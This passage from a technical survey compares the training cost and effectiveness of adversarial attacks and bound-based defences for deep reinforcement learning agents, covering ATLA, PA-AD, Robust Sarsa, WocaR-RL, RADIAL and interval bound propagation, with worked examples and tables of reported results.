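total steps / ordinary steps = (n / n₀) · (1 + k)

where k is the number of attacker steps per agent step.

For running time, let e be the time for one environment step and g the time for one gradient pass through a network. Each step also brings u passes for updating the learner that collected it and m passes for the attack's own gradients. Then co-training takes

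T = n(1 + k) · [e + g(u + m)]

A defence without an attacker has k = 0 and m = 0, but it needs b additional passes per step for bounds, searches or an extra critic. If its agent trains for n′ steps, it takes

T = n′ · [e + g(u + b)]

Both formulas assume that the two learners need the same amount of computation to update and that the computer does not collect data and update networks at the same time.

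Suppose the agent needs equally many steps with either method, the attacker gets as many steps as the agent, and the attack uses no gradients (n′ = n, k = 1, m = 0). Dropping the attacker then saves time only if

g·b < e + g·u

The calculations that replace the attacker must take less time per step than one more environment step and its updates. This condition is hard to meet in a fast simulator, where both e and g·u are small.

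### Hours on Hopper and Ant

Liang and colleagues timed five robust training methods on the same type of graphics card, which they list as a GeForce RTX 1080 Ti. The table adds the hours per million steps, calculated from their reported step counts.

| Method | Hopper: steps | Hours | Hours per million | Ant: steps | Hours | Hours per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 2M | 3.0 | 1.50 | 10M | 8.9 | 0.89 |
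| ATLA | 5M | 5.6 | 1.12 | 10M | 12.8 | 1.28 |
| PA-ATLA | 5M | 5.2 | 1.04 | 10M | 12.3 | 1.23 |
| RADIAL | 4M | 3.2 | 0.80 | 10M | 10.2 | 1.02 |
| WocaR-RL | 2M | 2.3 | 1.15 | 7.5M | 8.7 | 1.16 |

WocaR-RL takes 59% less time than ATLA on Hopper and 32% less on Ant. Nearly all of this saving comes from training for fewer steps. Per million listed steps, WocaR-RL is 3% slower than ATLA on Hopper and 9% faster on Ant. If ATLA had also stopped at 2 million steps on Hopper, it would have taken about 2.2 hours, slightly less than WocaR-RL.

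The saving is therefore real only if ATLA needs the longer run. Liang and colleagues tested this by also training ATLA agents for as many steps as WocaR-RL. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return under any of their attacks was 1,856 after the short run and 2,576 after the full one, so the extra steps helped. On Hopper, it rose only from 1,135 to 1,232, with standard deviations of about 300 between episodes, so the three million extra steps seem to have helped very little. On Walker2d, the longer run raised the return without attack from 2,664 to 3,842 but lowered the worst attacked return from 1,544 to 1,224. WocaR-RL had a higher worst return than ATLA on all three tasks at either length, so the comparison still favours it, though more clearly for robustness than for speed.

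Several of the paper's figures contradict each other. According to the appendix text, training on Ant takes 4 hours for WocaR-RL and at least 7 for the ATLA methods, but the table beside it lists 8.7 and at least 12.3. The 32% time saving reported for Ant in the main text agrees with the table, so the table is probably more reliable. According to the appendix, WocaR-RL trained for as many steps as plain PPO on every task, which would be 10 million on Ant instead of 7.5 million. Nakanishi and colleagues also list 10 million for WocaR-RL on Ant.

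The figure of 4 million steps for RADIAL on Hopper has the same problem, since according to the appendix it also trained for as long as plain PPO, which means 2 million steps. The timings fit 2 million better. At that number, RADIAL would take 7% more time per step than SA-PPO on Hopper, close to the 15% more it takes on Ant. At 4 million, it would take 47% less time per step, which is hard to explain when the two methods do such similar work.

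Liang and colleagues report that WocaR-RL's 50-step gradient search for the worst action for its critic takes 1.68 seconds per batch of 128 and 18% of the training time. But the 2 million training steps on Hopper contain 15,625 batches of 128, and searching each batch once would take more than seven hours, about three times as long as the whole 2.3-hour run. The figures do fit if the search takes 1.68 seconds per round of data collection. Hopper has 976 rounds, so the searches would take 27 minutes, or 20% of the run, which is close to the reported 18%.

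### Why "double" depends on whose steps count

On Ant, Liang and colleagues list 10 million steps for ATLA and 10 million for SA-PPO, which has no attacker. By that count the attacker needs no experience at all. Nakanishi and colleagues give ATLA twice as many steps as PPO on every task:

| Method (millions of steps) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO and SA-PPO | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
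| ATLA and PA-ATLA | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| WocaR-RL with PPO | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| SAC and VALT | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| SAC agent with PPO attacker | 6 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 13 |

VALT is the method that Nakanishi and colleagues propose, which works out the attack from the agent's own critic.

The most likely explanation is that Liang and colleagues counted only the agent's steps, while Nakanishi and colleagues counted both players'. Liang and colleagues trained ATLA for 2,441 iterations on Hopper and 4,882 on Ant. At about 2,048 steps per iteration, that comes to 5 and 10 million steps, the totals they list. Including the attacker's batches would double these to 10 and 20 million, the totals Nakanishi and colleagues report.

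The baseline matters as well. Liang and colleagues trained plain PPO on Hopper for 2 million steps, while Nakanishi and colleagues used 5 million. Dividing ATLA's steps by PPO's gives:

| Way of counting | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, as listed | 5M / 2M = 2.5 | 10M / 10M = 1 |
| Liang and colleagues, both players | 10M / 2M = 5 | 20M / 10M = 2 |
| Nakanishi and colleagues | 10M / 5M = 2 | 20M / 10M = 2 |

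The second table row for Hopper shows both factors in the formula. The agent trained 2.5 times as long as a plain PPO agent, and the attacker's turns doubled that. In the longer table, WocaR-RL appears to need fewer steps than the PPO baseline, even though it builds on PPO. This probably reflects how long each group chose to train and has little to do with the defence.

Doubling also applies only to pairs of learners that need similar amounts of data. Nakanishi and colleagues built a co-training baseline with a SAC agent and a PPO attacker. On Hopper, the SAC agent needs only 0.5 million steps alone, but the pair needs 5.5 million. If the extra 5 million steps went to the attacker, the step ratio is 1 + 5/0.5 = 11. The ratio is 6 on HalfCheetah and about 4.3 on the other two tasks. The pair still uses fewer steps than ATLA with two PPO learners, but keeping the attacker on-policy loses most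 of the data saved by switching to an off-policy agent.

### Training times at equal numbers of steps

Andam and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by training every method on HalfCheetah for 2 million steps with the same plain network of two layers of 64 units. They also report data collection time and optimisation time separately. The times are almost certainly in hours. PPO's data collection time of 0.25 would then mean about 2,200 environment steps a second. If the unit were minutes, the rate would be 133,000 steps a second, far too fast for two simulated robots on ordinary processors.

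| Method | Total | Collecting data | Optimisation | Total relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.18 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| SA regulariser | 2.19 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 2.40 | 0.38 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| WocaR-RL | 2.49 | 0.38 | 2.10 | 2.1 |
| ATLA | 2.53 | 0.77 | 1.73 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4.57 | 2.83 | 1.73 | 3.9 |
| Advis, batch size near the others' | 1.67 | 0.41 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| Advis, standard settings | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7 |

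The ATLA methods seem to have used 2 million steps for each player, since the published algorithm counts each player's steps separately. The timings support this, because ATLA spends twice as long collecting data as WocaR-RL does.

Yet the two methods take almost the same total time. Without an attacker, WocaR-RL saves 0.39 on data collection, but its optimisation takes 0.37 longer. The totals differ by 0.04, less than the standard deviation of WocaR-RL's training time (0.09). Dropping the attacker here halves the number of environment steps but saves almost no time. The hours Liang and colleagues reported for Hopper are consistent with this once the number of agent steps is equal, although they came from different code, hardware and networks.

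This is because data collection takes only about a fifth of PPO's time, and updates take most of the rest. ATLA doubles both, so it takes roughly twice as long as PPO. The regulariser and RADIAL leave the number of steps unchanged but roughly double the optimisation time. Calculating bounds on the network's output accounts for 0.60 of the regulariser's total and 0.67 of RADIAL's. For WocaR-RL the bounds take only 0.01, so its additional time probably goes into the gradient searches and the extra critic.

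Andam and colleagues found that PA-ATLA takes much longer than ATLA for the same number of steps, with the whole difference in data collection. The gradient computed inside each attack is probably the cause. The extra 2.06 hours over 4 million steps come to about 1.9 milliseconds per step, several times as long as simulating the robot takes. But Liang and colleagues measured PA-ATLA as slightly faster than ATLA on both Hopper and Ant. They used graphics cards instead of Xeon processors and wrote their attacks differently, so the time an attack gradient takes evidently depends heavily on the implementation.

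Advis, Andam and colleagues' own method, estimates worst-case return by reweighting trajectories the agent has already collected. Its standard version does everything PPO does and more, yet finishes sooner than plain PPO because it ran five copies of the simulator in parallel and used larger batches. The other methods, according to the paper, ran two copies. With a batch size close to theirs, Advis's time rises from 0.87 to 1.67, which is 41% more than PPO's. This is a fairer measure of the time the method itself takes, and it is still the lowest total of any robust method in the comparison.

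Even without an attacker, one method can take about twice as long to train as another that uses the same number of environment steps. Liang and colleagues trained three robust versions of DQN on Atari games for 6 million frames each on the same hardware. SA-DQN, which uses the SA regulariser, took about 35 hours, RADIAL-DQN 17 and WocaR-DQN 18.

Methods that take equally long per run can need different amounts of time for hyperparameter search. Under the reading of the grids that gives the fewest runs, a full search on HalfCheetah would take 182 hours for ATLA (72 runs of 2.53 hours each), 90 hours for WocaR-RL (36 runs of 2.49 hours each) and 53 hours for the SA regulariser (24 runs). Repeating each setting from several random starts multiplies these totals. Researchers can save time by searching on one task and reusing the settings, but this is risky for ATLA, whose best attacker settings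 differ between tasks.

### A fast simulator and a real robot

A hypothetical example shows when the attacker's steps matter more than the calculations that replace them. Suppose an agent needs 2 million steps with any method, and a learned attacker needs another 2 million. Updates take 1.5 ms per step. A gradient-based attack adds 2 ms per step, and a defence without an attacker adds 2.5 ms. These times per step are close to what Andam and colleagues' timings imply.

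The simulator takes 0.5 ms per environment step. The robot acts 20 times a second, so a step takes 50 ms.

| Method | Simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker without gradients | 4M × 2 ms = 2.2 hours | 4M × 51.5 ms = 57 hours |
| Attacker with gradients | 4M × 4 ms = 4.4 hours | 4M × 53.5 ms = 59 hours |
| No attacker | 2M × 4.5 ms = 2.5 hours | 2M × 54 ms = 30 hours |

In the simulator, calculations take 75% of the training time with the simpler attacker and 89% without an attacker. Removing the attacker makes training slightly slower. An engineer who wants to save time there should look for faster ways to compute gradients and bounds, or use fewer updates.

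On the robot, environment steps take more than 90% of the time with every method. Removing the attacker nearly halves the training time, while the gradients inside the attack add only two hours to 57 hours of training. Falls make the difference larger because resets take time. If the robot falls every 200 steps and someone needs half a minute to set it upright, resets add an average of 150 ms per step, three times the length of the step itself. An attacker rewarded when the robot falls will probably increase the reset time further.

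Co-training with the simpler attacker and defending without an attacker take equal time when g·b = e + g·u, which here gives e = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1 ms per environment step. Co-training is faster when e is below 1 ms, and running many copies of a simulator in parallel can bring the effective time per step far below that. At the robot's 50 ms per step, a defence without an attacker could use up to 51.5 ms of additional calculations per step before co-training became equally fast.

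## Making the attacker cheaper

When full co-training would require too many resources, several methods can keep an attacker in the loop by reducing what it has to learn. The least demanding method uses an attacker that needs no training. These methods save environment steps, usually in exchange for more gradient computations or a weaker attack.

### Gradient attacks during training

An attacker without its own policy can follow a gradient through the agent's existing networks. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained agents against this kind of attacker using DDPG and a variant of DQN. Both algorithms are off-policy, and DDPG trains a policy network for continuous actions alongside a Q critic.

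With DDPG, the attack computes the gradient of the critic's value with respect to the observation and samples 200 false observations along the direction that lowers the value. It runs the policy on each one and uses the critic to value the resulting action in the true state. The agent then sees the observation whose action has the lowest value. Valuing the actions in the true state is useful because the gradient comes from the older formula, which uses the false observation in both arguments of Q. Some candidates therefore lower the critic's output without leading to a bad action, and this check filters them out.

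Each attack needs one gradient and 200 evaluations of the policy and critic, but no extra environment steps. However, Pattanaik and colleagues first trained an ordinary agent and then retrained it under attack for the same number of steps, which doubles the total, as ATLA's attacker does. Starting with a competent agent reduces the risk that the attack prevents it from learning the task at all.

The retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary agents trained for equally long when the researchers changed physical properties such as a cart's mass or a pole's length, but Pattanaik and colleagues did not test them on falsified observations. Zhang and colleagues ran that test on their own agents in 2020, with poor results. On Hopper, DDPG agents attacked at every training step had a return of 973 without attack, compared with 3,302 after ordinary training, and 24 under the strongest attack,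 compared with 606. On the Atari game Pong, a DQN agent attacked in half of its training frames scored 10 without attack, while an ordinary agent scored the maximum of 21. Ten-step PGD reduced both to −21, the lowest possible score.

Training against gradient attacks worked better in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), which used it to train an on-policy agent on another Atari game, BankHeist. Under the strongest attack at ε = 3/255, this agent's return was 521, compared with 284 for an ordinary agent. Without an attack, its return was 948, lower than the ordinary agent's 1,228.

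Even with an accurate critic, a gradient attack may not do the most damage, because the critic normally predicts the return without further attacks. Suppose the agent can go left, to a state worth 10, or right, to a state worth 4. In the left state, an attacker can cause a mistake that reduces the return to 0, while the right state is safe. The critic gives right the lower value, so a gradient attack pushes the agent right, and the return is 4. An attacker that plans ahead lets the agent go left and attacks there, reducing the return to 0. Sun and colleagues use small problems of this kind to prove that four common types of attack without a learned policy can all miss the strongest attack.

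### Robust Sarsa: a critic trained for the attack

Robust Sarsa, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, replaces the agent's own critic with a new Q network. To train this network, the program runs the frozen agent and records each state, action, reward, next state and next action (the initials spell "sarsa"). It then minimises

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

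The first sum trains the network to satisfy the Bellman equation. The second penalises sharp changes in the network's estimate when the action changes slightly, for example by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this penalty, estimation errors can create steep slopes in the network's output, and a gradient attack would follow them. Once the network is trained, the attacker uses several gradient steps to search for the observation s̃ that minimises Q(s, π(s̃)).

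This is an easier learning problem than training an attack policy, because the network only has to predict the results of fixed behaviour, which requires no exploration. An example command for the software library of Andam and colleagues gives Robust Sarsa 100,000 environment steps on Hopper, while Sun and colleagues trained their attack policies on the same task for 2 million steps. The comparison is rough, since the example may not match the settings used in the published tests.

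Robust Sarsa often does more damage than a trained attack policy, even though it is short-sighted. Andam and colleagues tested 18 agents, trained with six methods on three tasks, against newly trained attackers. Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return for ten agents, SA-RL for seven and PA-AD for one, although some of the differences were tiny. A short-sighted attack with a good critic can therefore do more damage than a poorly trained far-sighted policy.

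Both groups used Robust Sarsa only to test finished agents. In a training loop, its critic would need regular retraining as the agent changed. Robust Sarsa is easier to use as an occasional check on saved agents.

### PA-AD: choosing an action instead of an observation

SA-RL has to output a shift for every observation coordinate. PA-AD (policy adversarial actor director), by Sun and colleagues, divides this job between two parts. A learned policy, the director, receives the true state and chooses a target action â that it wants the agent to take. The second part, which they call the actor, does not learn. It searches within the budget for the observation that brings the agent's action closest to the target:

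s̃ = argmin of ‖π(s̃) − â‖, subject to ‖s̃ − s‖∞ ≤ ε

One FGSM step through the agent's network usually replaces the full search. The agent acts on s̃, the program records (s, â, −r, s′), and PPO updates the director. Unlike SA-RL, this method needs the agent's weights.

On Ant, the director outputs 8 torques instead of 111 shifts. The number of outputs falls from 17 to 6 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and from 11 to 3 on Hopper. The network as a whole shrinks by a smaller proportion, because the director still takes the whole state as input. With two hidden layers of 64 units, an attacker for Ant would shrink from 18,543 parameters to 11,848.

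The larger benefit is less exploration. Small changes to Ant's 111 inputs can affect its eight torques in at most eight independent directions, so at least 103 directions have almost no effect on what the agent does. SA-RL has to learn by trial and error which directions matter, while PA-AD can compute them from the agent's network.

The gradient also makes the attack harmful before the director has learned anything. If one torque depends equally strongly on all 111 inputs, FGSM shifts every input so that the effects add up. If the shifts had random signs, most of the effects would cancel, and the torque would typically move only about a tenth as far (√111 is about 10.5). Sun and colleagues observed this early harm on Ant, where PA-AD greatly reduced the agent's return from the start of the director's training.

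Against ordinary PPO agents, PA-AD did more damage than SA-RL on three of the four tasks. It lowered the return to 160 on Hopper, 804 on Walker2d and −2,580 on Ant, compared with 636, 1,086 and −872 for SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL did more damage, lowering the return to −660, compared with −356 for PA-AD. On Pong, where the agent observes images, SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21 with the same number of training steps.

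PA-AD also needed less tuning. Sun and colleagues tried 216 combinations of hyperparameters for each method on Walker2d. Only one SA-RL attacker lowered the return to between 1,000 and 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to the return without attack. About a fifth of the PA-AD attackers lowered it below 2,000.

### What the optimality claim requires

Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director produces an optimal attack, meaning that no other attacker with the same budget can lower the agent's return further. For an agent whose action follows directly from the current observation, suppose the strongest attacker would show it an observation s̃* that makes it take action a*. The director can choose a* as its target, and an exact search will find an observation that produces it. This observation may differ from s̃*, but the environment responds only to the action, so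 the damage is the same.

For an agent that chooses randomly among a few actions, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the search shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. The value of a state either only rises or only falls as the probabilities move in that direction, so the attacker gains nothing by stopping partway.

The proof assumes a finite set of states and a fixed agent with no memory. If the agent uses an LSTM, two false observations can produce the same action now but affect its memory differently, which may change its later actions. The proof also requires an exact search and a fully trained director, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that practical training guarantees neither.

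The FGSM step only roughly approximates an exact search because its result depends on the target's direction, not its distance. In the invented example used earlier to compare FGSM with PGD, the agent's action without attack was 0.2. Whether the director's target is 0.25, 0.7 or 5, FGSM adds 0.1 to both coordinates and the agent takes action 0.3. Any target below 0.2 leads to −0.5. The director can therefore force only two actions, although the budget allows any action from −0.5 to 0.7. Four PGD steps would reach 0.7. Sun and colleagues found one step sufficient against ordinary agents, but used 30 steps of PGD against Atari agents that other groups had trained to be robust.

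### How well PA-ATLA works

PA-ATLA replaces SA-RL with PA-AD in the alternating loop. Sun and colleagues compared it with the strongest version of ATLA, which has an LSTM and the SA regulariser. They trained for 5 million steps, or 10 million on Ant, and reported the agent with median robustness out of 21 runs.

| Task | ATLA: no attack | SA-RL | PA-AD | PA-ATLA: no attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
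| Hopper | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

On every task, ATLA has the higher return under SA-RL, by 71 to 243 points, while PA-ATLA has the higher return under PA-AD, by more than 1,000. This supports the earlier, weaker evidence that agents adapt to the kind of attacker they train with. PA-ATLA also has the higher worst result on all four tasks, although on Hopper its lowest return, 1,529, comes under SA-RL.

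Sun and colleagues also report that PA-ATLA needs fewer training steps, based on shorter runs of 2 million steps (5 million on Ant). At this length, PA-ATLA's worst return was again better than ATLA's on every task. A stricter test compares these short PA-ATLA runs with full ATLA runs. The short runs did much better on Ant, with a worst return of 2,403 against 220, but worse on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, with worst returns of 1,024, 1,072 and 1,670. The saving is clearest on Ant, where PA-AD removes the most outputs.

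Andam and colleagues later trained both methods for 2 million steps with plain networks and no regulariser. Under newly trained attackers, PA-ATLA's worst return was 1,934 on HalfCheetah and 1,624 on Walker2d, compared with 343 and 222 for ATLA. ATLA did better on Hopper, with 869 against 615. PA-AD was never the most damaging attack on the PA-ATLA agents, which again fits the idea that they had adapted to it.

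### Why an easier learning problem can take longer

Andam and colleagues found that PA-ATLA took almost twice as long to train as ATLA for the same number of steps. At each step, ATLA's attacker, SA-RL, runs only its own network, once. PA-ATLA's attacker, PA-AD, runs the director, computes a gradient through the agent's network, and runs the agent again on the false observation. The simulator has to wait for these computations because the next state depends on the agent's action.

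PPO can update on 64 recorded steps at a time, but an attack gradient can cover only one observation from each copy of the simulator running in parallel. Andam and colleagues ran two copies, so the two players' 4 million steps required about 2 million gradient calls for the attack. With common PPO settings, the updates for both players would take about 625,000 calls. Each attack call involves little arithmetic, but for small networks the fixed overhead of a call can take most of the time. Running 32 copies would reduce the number of attack calls to 125,000. A PGD search with ten steps would multiply the number of attack calls by ten.

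Some of the extra time can be avoided. Sun and colleagues found that training a PA-AD attacker against a fixed agent took 20 to 24% less time than training an SA-RL attacker on the three tasks where they timed both. The relative saving was about the same on Ant (23%) as on Walker2d (24%), although they had expected the largest advantage on Ant because its observations have many coordinates.

### Warm starts and reused attack directions

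ATLA already saves a great deal of training by keeping its attacker's weights from one round to the next. Training a new attacker for 2 million steps in each of the 2,441 rounds that Liang and colleagues ran on Hopper would take nearly 5 billion steps. But an attacker that continues from its old weights may keep exploiting the same weakness and never find others.

Gradient attacks can also reuse earlier computation. *CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks DreamerV3, an agent that feeds each camera image into a learned model of the world and acts on that model's internal memory. Before the attack, it runs the frozen agent and uses PGD to find perturbations that lower the critic's prediction. It then uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in these perturbations, and keeps 32. During the attack, it adjusts only the strengths of those directions instead of all 12,288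 pixel values in each image. It starts from the previous image's strengths and smooths the changes over time.

On a simulated walking task, CIVA lowered the return by 26%, from 952 to about 704. An older attack that adds the same fixed pattern to every image lowered it to 731, so most of the reduction was possible without any calculation during the episode. CIVA saves computation by needing only a few gradient steps per image. Each step takes at least as much computation as a step of ordinary PGD, because the program still computes the gradient for all the pixels before reducing it to 32 numbers.

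Wang and colleagues tested CIVA only as an attack on frozen agents. Its 32 directions come from one agent's critic, so they would probably become outdated during adversarial training. Updating them would require new runs of the agent and new PGD searches, and the update interval would be another setting to tune.

### Choosing an attacker

| Attacker | What it has to learn | Work at each attacked step | Tested for |
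|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the agent's critic | nothing | one or more gradients | training and attack |
| Robust Sarsa | a Q network for each fixed agent | several gradients | attack |
| SA-RL | a policy with one output per observation coordinate | one run of its network | training (ATLA) and attack |
| PA-AD | a policy that chooses target actions | usually one gradient | training (PA-ATLA) and attack |
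| CIVA | 32 directions for each fixed agent | a few gradients | attack |

A gradient attack may be enough when the agent has a reliable Q critic and a bad action does immediate damage. The evidence for training with it is poor on walking robots, where a failure can build up over many steps. SA-RL is a reasonable choice when observations are small and the simulator is fast. PA-AD is better suited to images and other large observations, and to real robots, where the time spent computing attack gradients hardly matters.

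The training attacker is too weak if the agent earns a high return during training but collapses against a new attacker trained after the agent is frozen. If the new attacker is the same kind as the training attacker, the training attacker probably learned too little or became stuck on one weakness. Andam and colleagues' ATLA agent on HalfCheetah fits this description, with a return of 5,401 without attack and 343 under a new SA-RL attacker. If only a different kind of attacker succeeds, the agent has probably adapted to the kind it trained with. On Ant, the ATLA agent that Sun and colleagues tested had a return of 3,765 under SA-RL but only 220 under PA-AD.

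## Replacing the attacker with bounds on the policy's output

Even an attacker that needs little compute has to search for a harmful observation, and it can miss the worst one. Another approach is to calculate bounds on the policy's output that hold for every observation within the perturbation budget, and to include those bounds in the training loss. The agent then trains on ordinary experience, without an attacker.

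### Passing an interval through a network

Researchers call this kind of calculation convex relaxation. An invented policy network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output shows how it works:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂ − 0.2)

a = h₁ − h₂

The function max(0, z), known as a ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The true observation is x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, so the agent's average action is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker can show the agent any x₁ from 0.4 to 0.6 and any x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

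The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), follows the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity through the network.

| Quantity | True value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| h₁ | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| x₁ − x₂ − 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| a = h₁ − h₂ | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

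IBP's lower bound on the action, 0.2, combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂. No attack within the budget can push the action below 0.2, but none can reach it, because the lowest h₁ requires x₁ = 0.4 and the highest h₂ requires x₁ = 0.6. IBP does not account for the two hidden units depending on the same inputs. The exact range of the action is 0.4 to 0.8.

Tighter methods such as CROWN keep track of the inputs by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. The input z of the second hidden unit lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and over that range max(0, z) is never below z and never above 0.75z + 0.075. The region between the lines is convex, which explains the name of the technique. Substituting the lines for h₂ gives

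a ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) − 0.075 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 0.075 ≥ 0.35

a ≤ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ − 0.2) = 2x₂ + 0.2 ≤ 0.8

The result, 0.35 to 0.8, is nearly exact. CROWN needs more computation than IBP because it has to carry the lines back through every layer, while IBP takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses intervals for the hidden layers and lines for the output.

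The bounds on the policy's output are functions of the network's weights, so training can use their gradients to narrow them. They need narrowing because interval bound propagation (IBP) gives very wide bounds for an ordinary network with several layers. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* that image classifiers trained with such bounds in the loss have reached much higher guaranteed accuracy, even when the same bounding method gave only loose guarantees before that training.

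### The SA regulariser

The most direct way to use the limits is to penalise their distance from the usual output. The SA regulariser does this to reduce D, the total variation distance in the theorem that bounds the damage an attacker can do. Total variation is hard to compute for continuous actions, so Zhang and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, which gives an upper bound on D through D ≤ √(KL/2).

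For continuous actions, PPO normally draws each action from a Gaussian, or bell curve. The network outputs the mean μ(s), and the standard deviation σ is the same in every state. The training loss is then

loss = PPO loss + κ · Σ over s of max over s̃ of ½ Σᵢ (μᵢ(s̃) − μᵢ(s))² / σᵢ²

where i runs over the action dimensions and κ sets the weight of the penalty. Convex relaxation replaces the maximum over s̃ with a guaranteed upper limit, which it gets by taking whichever end of the output interval lies further from μ(s).

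In the invented network, the mean is 0.6. If σ = 0.2, the penalty is ½(0.2/0.2)² = 0.5 with the exact range, 0.78 with the straight-line bounds, and 2 with the IBP bounds. Looser bounds therefore have much the same effect as a larger κ, except that the increase varies from state to state.

Other algorithms need other penalties. DDPG always takes the same action in a given state, so even a tiny change in that action would make the total variation distance 1. Zhang and colleagues add imaginary Gaussian noise to the action, which makes the distance roughly proportional to the size of the change, and penalise that. For DQN, the penalty in each state is

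max( largest value over s̃ and a ≠ a* of [ Q(s̃, a) − Q(s̃, a*) ], −c )

Here a* is the action the agent chooses at the true observation. The penalty falls until a* beats every other action by at least c at every allowed observation, and a larger margin doesn't reduce it further.

The program can estimate the maximum by gradient search, which gives a lower bound, instead of convex relaxation, which gives an upper bound. The table below shows returns from the 2020 paper, first without attack and then under attack. For the PPO agents, the return under attack is the lowest average across several attacks, including Robust Sarsa. The DQN agents faced ten-step PGD.

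| Agent and task | Gradient search | Convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |
| DQN, BankHeist | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 |
| DQN, Freeway | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 |

On Humanoid, a simulated person whose observations contain 376 numbers, ordinary PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under attack. Both versions of the penalty improved on ordinary PPO, both with and without an attack. Under attack, gradient search did better than relaxation on all three PPO tasks, although the difference on Walker2d is smaller than the standard deviation between episodes. Relaxation did better on the three DQN games, possibly because a DQN agent switches actions as soon as another Q value becomes the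 largest, while a PPO agent loses little if its action moves slightly further than the search predicted.

Relaxation also provides guarantees. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of decisions during play that could be proven safe from any attack at ε = 1/255. For agents trained with relaxation, it was 100% on Pong and Freeway, 98% on BankHeist and 48% on RoadRunner, compared with 0% on all four games for agents trained with gradient search. The RoadRunner agent kept its full score under PGD even though about half its decisions had no guarantee, so a missing guarantee does not mean an attack exists. For most tasks, a guarantee about single actions can't be turned into a guarantee about the return.

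Andam and colleagues later found that the published code for the noisy gradient search made the noise far too small while ε was still growing from zero. As a result, the search barely left the true observation, where the gradient is zero. Most later codebases copied the mistake. Agents trained with this code probably had almost no effective penalty early in training, which may have helped them learn the task. Andam and colleagues also tried power iteration, which starts from a random direction. One step found larger changes than ten steps of the noisy search, though the changes from both methods were far below the limits from convex relaxation.

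### RADIAL: a pessimistic version of the ordinary loss

The SA regulariser penalises a change in action whether it helps or harms the agent. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, uses the limits to calculate how bad the ordinary training loss could become:

loss = κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · adversarial loss

In this formula, κ = 1 means ordinary training, so a larger κ makes the agent less robust, the opposite of its effect in the SA regulariser.

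RADIAL replaces the action's new probability in PPO's ratio ρ with a worst-case value. If the action turned out better than expected (advantage A ≥ 0), it uses the lowest probability that an attack might give the action, and otherwise it uses the highest. The rest of the PPO formula, including the clipping, stays the same. The result is an upper bound on the loss under any attack within the budget. Lowering this bound trains the policy to keep good actions likely and bad ones unlikely even when it is attacked.

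For a Gaussian policy, "probability" here means the height of the bell curve at the chosen action. The height is lowest when the mean is as far from the action as the limits allow, and highest when it is as close as they allow. Suppose the invented policy, with mean 0.6 and σ = 0.2, took the action 0.7 and has not changed since, so the ordinary ratio is 1.

| Limits on the mean | Worst-case ratio if A > 0 | Worst-case ratio if A < 0 |
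|---|---|---|
| Exact, 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Straight lines, 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.13 |
| IBP, 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.13 |

For a good action with A = 1, the loss rises from −1 to −0.37 with exact limits and to −0.05 with IBP. For a bad action with A = −1, it rises from 1 to 1.13 in all three cases, because the worst an attacker could do is centre the bell curve on that action.

Andam and colleagues point out that RADIAL's released code uses a different formula from the paper. The code takes the smallest of six terms, which use the lower, upper and ordinary ratios, each with and without clipping. The two formulas should still give the same number, because the lower ratio always produces the smallest term when A is positive, and the upper ratio does when A is negative.

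Oikarinen and colleagues also derived upper bounds on the losses of DQN and A3C (an on-policy algorithm), but another loss worked better for both. For DQN, it compares the chosen action a with every other action y:

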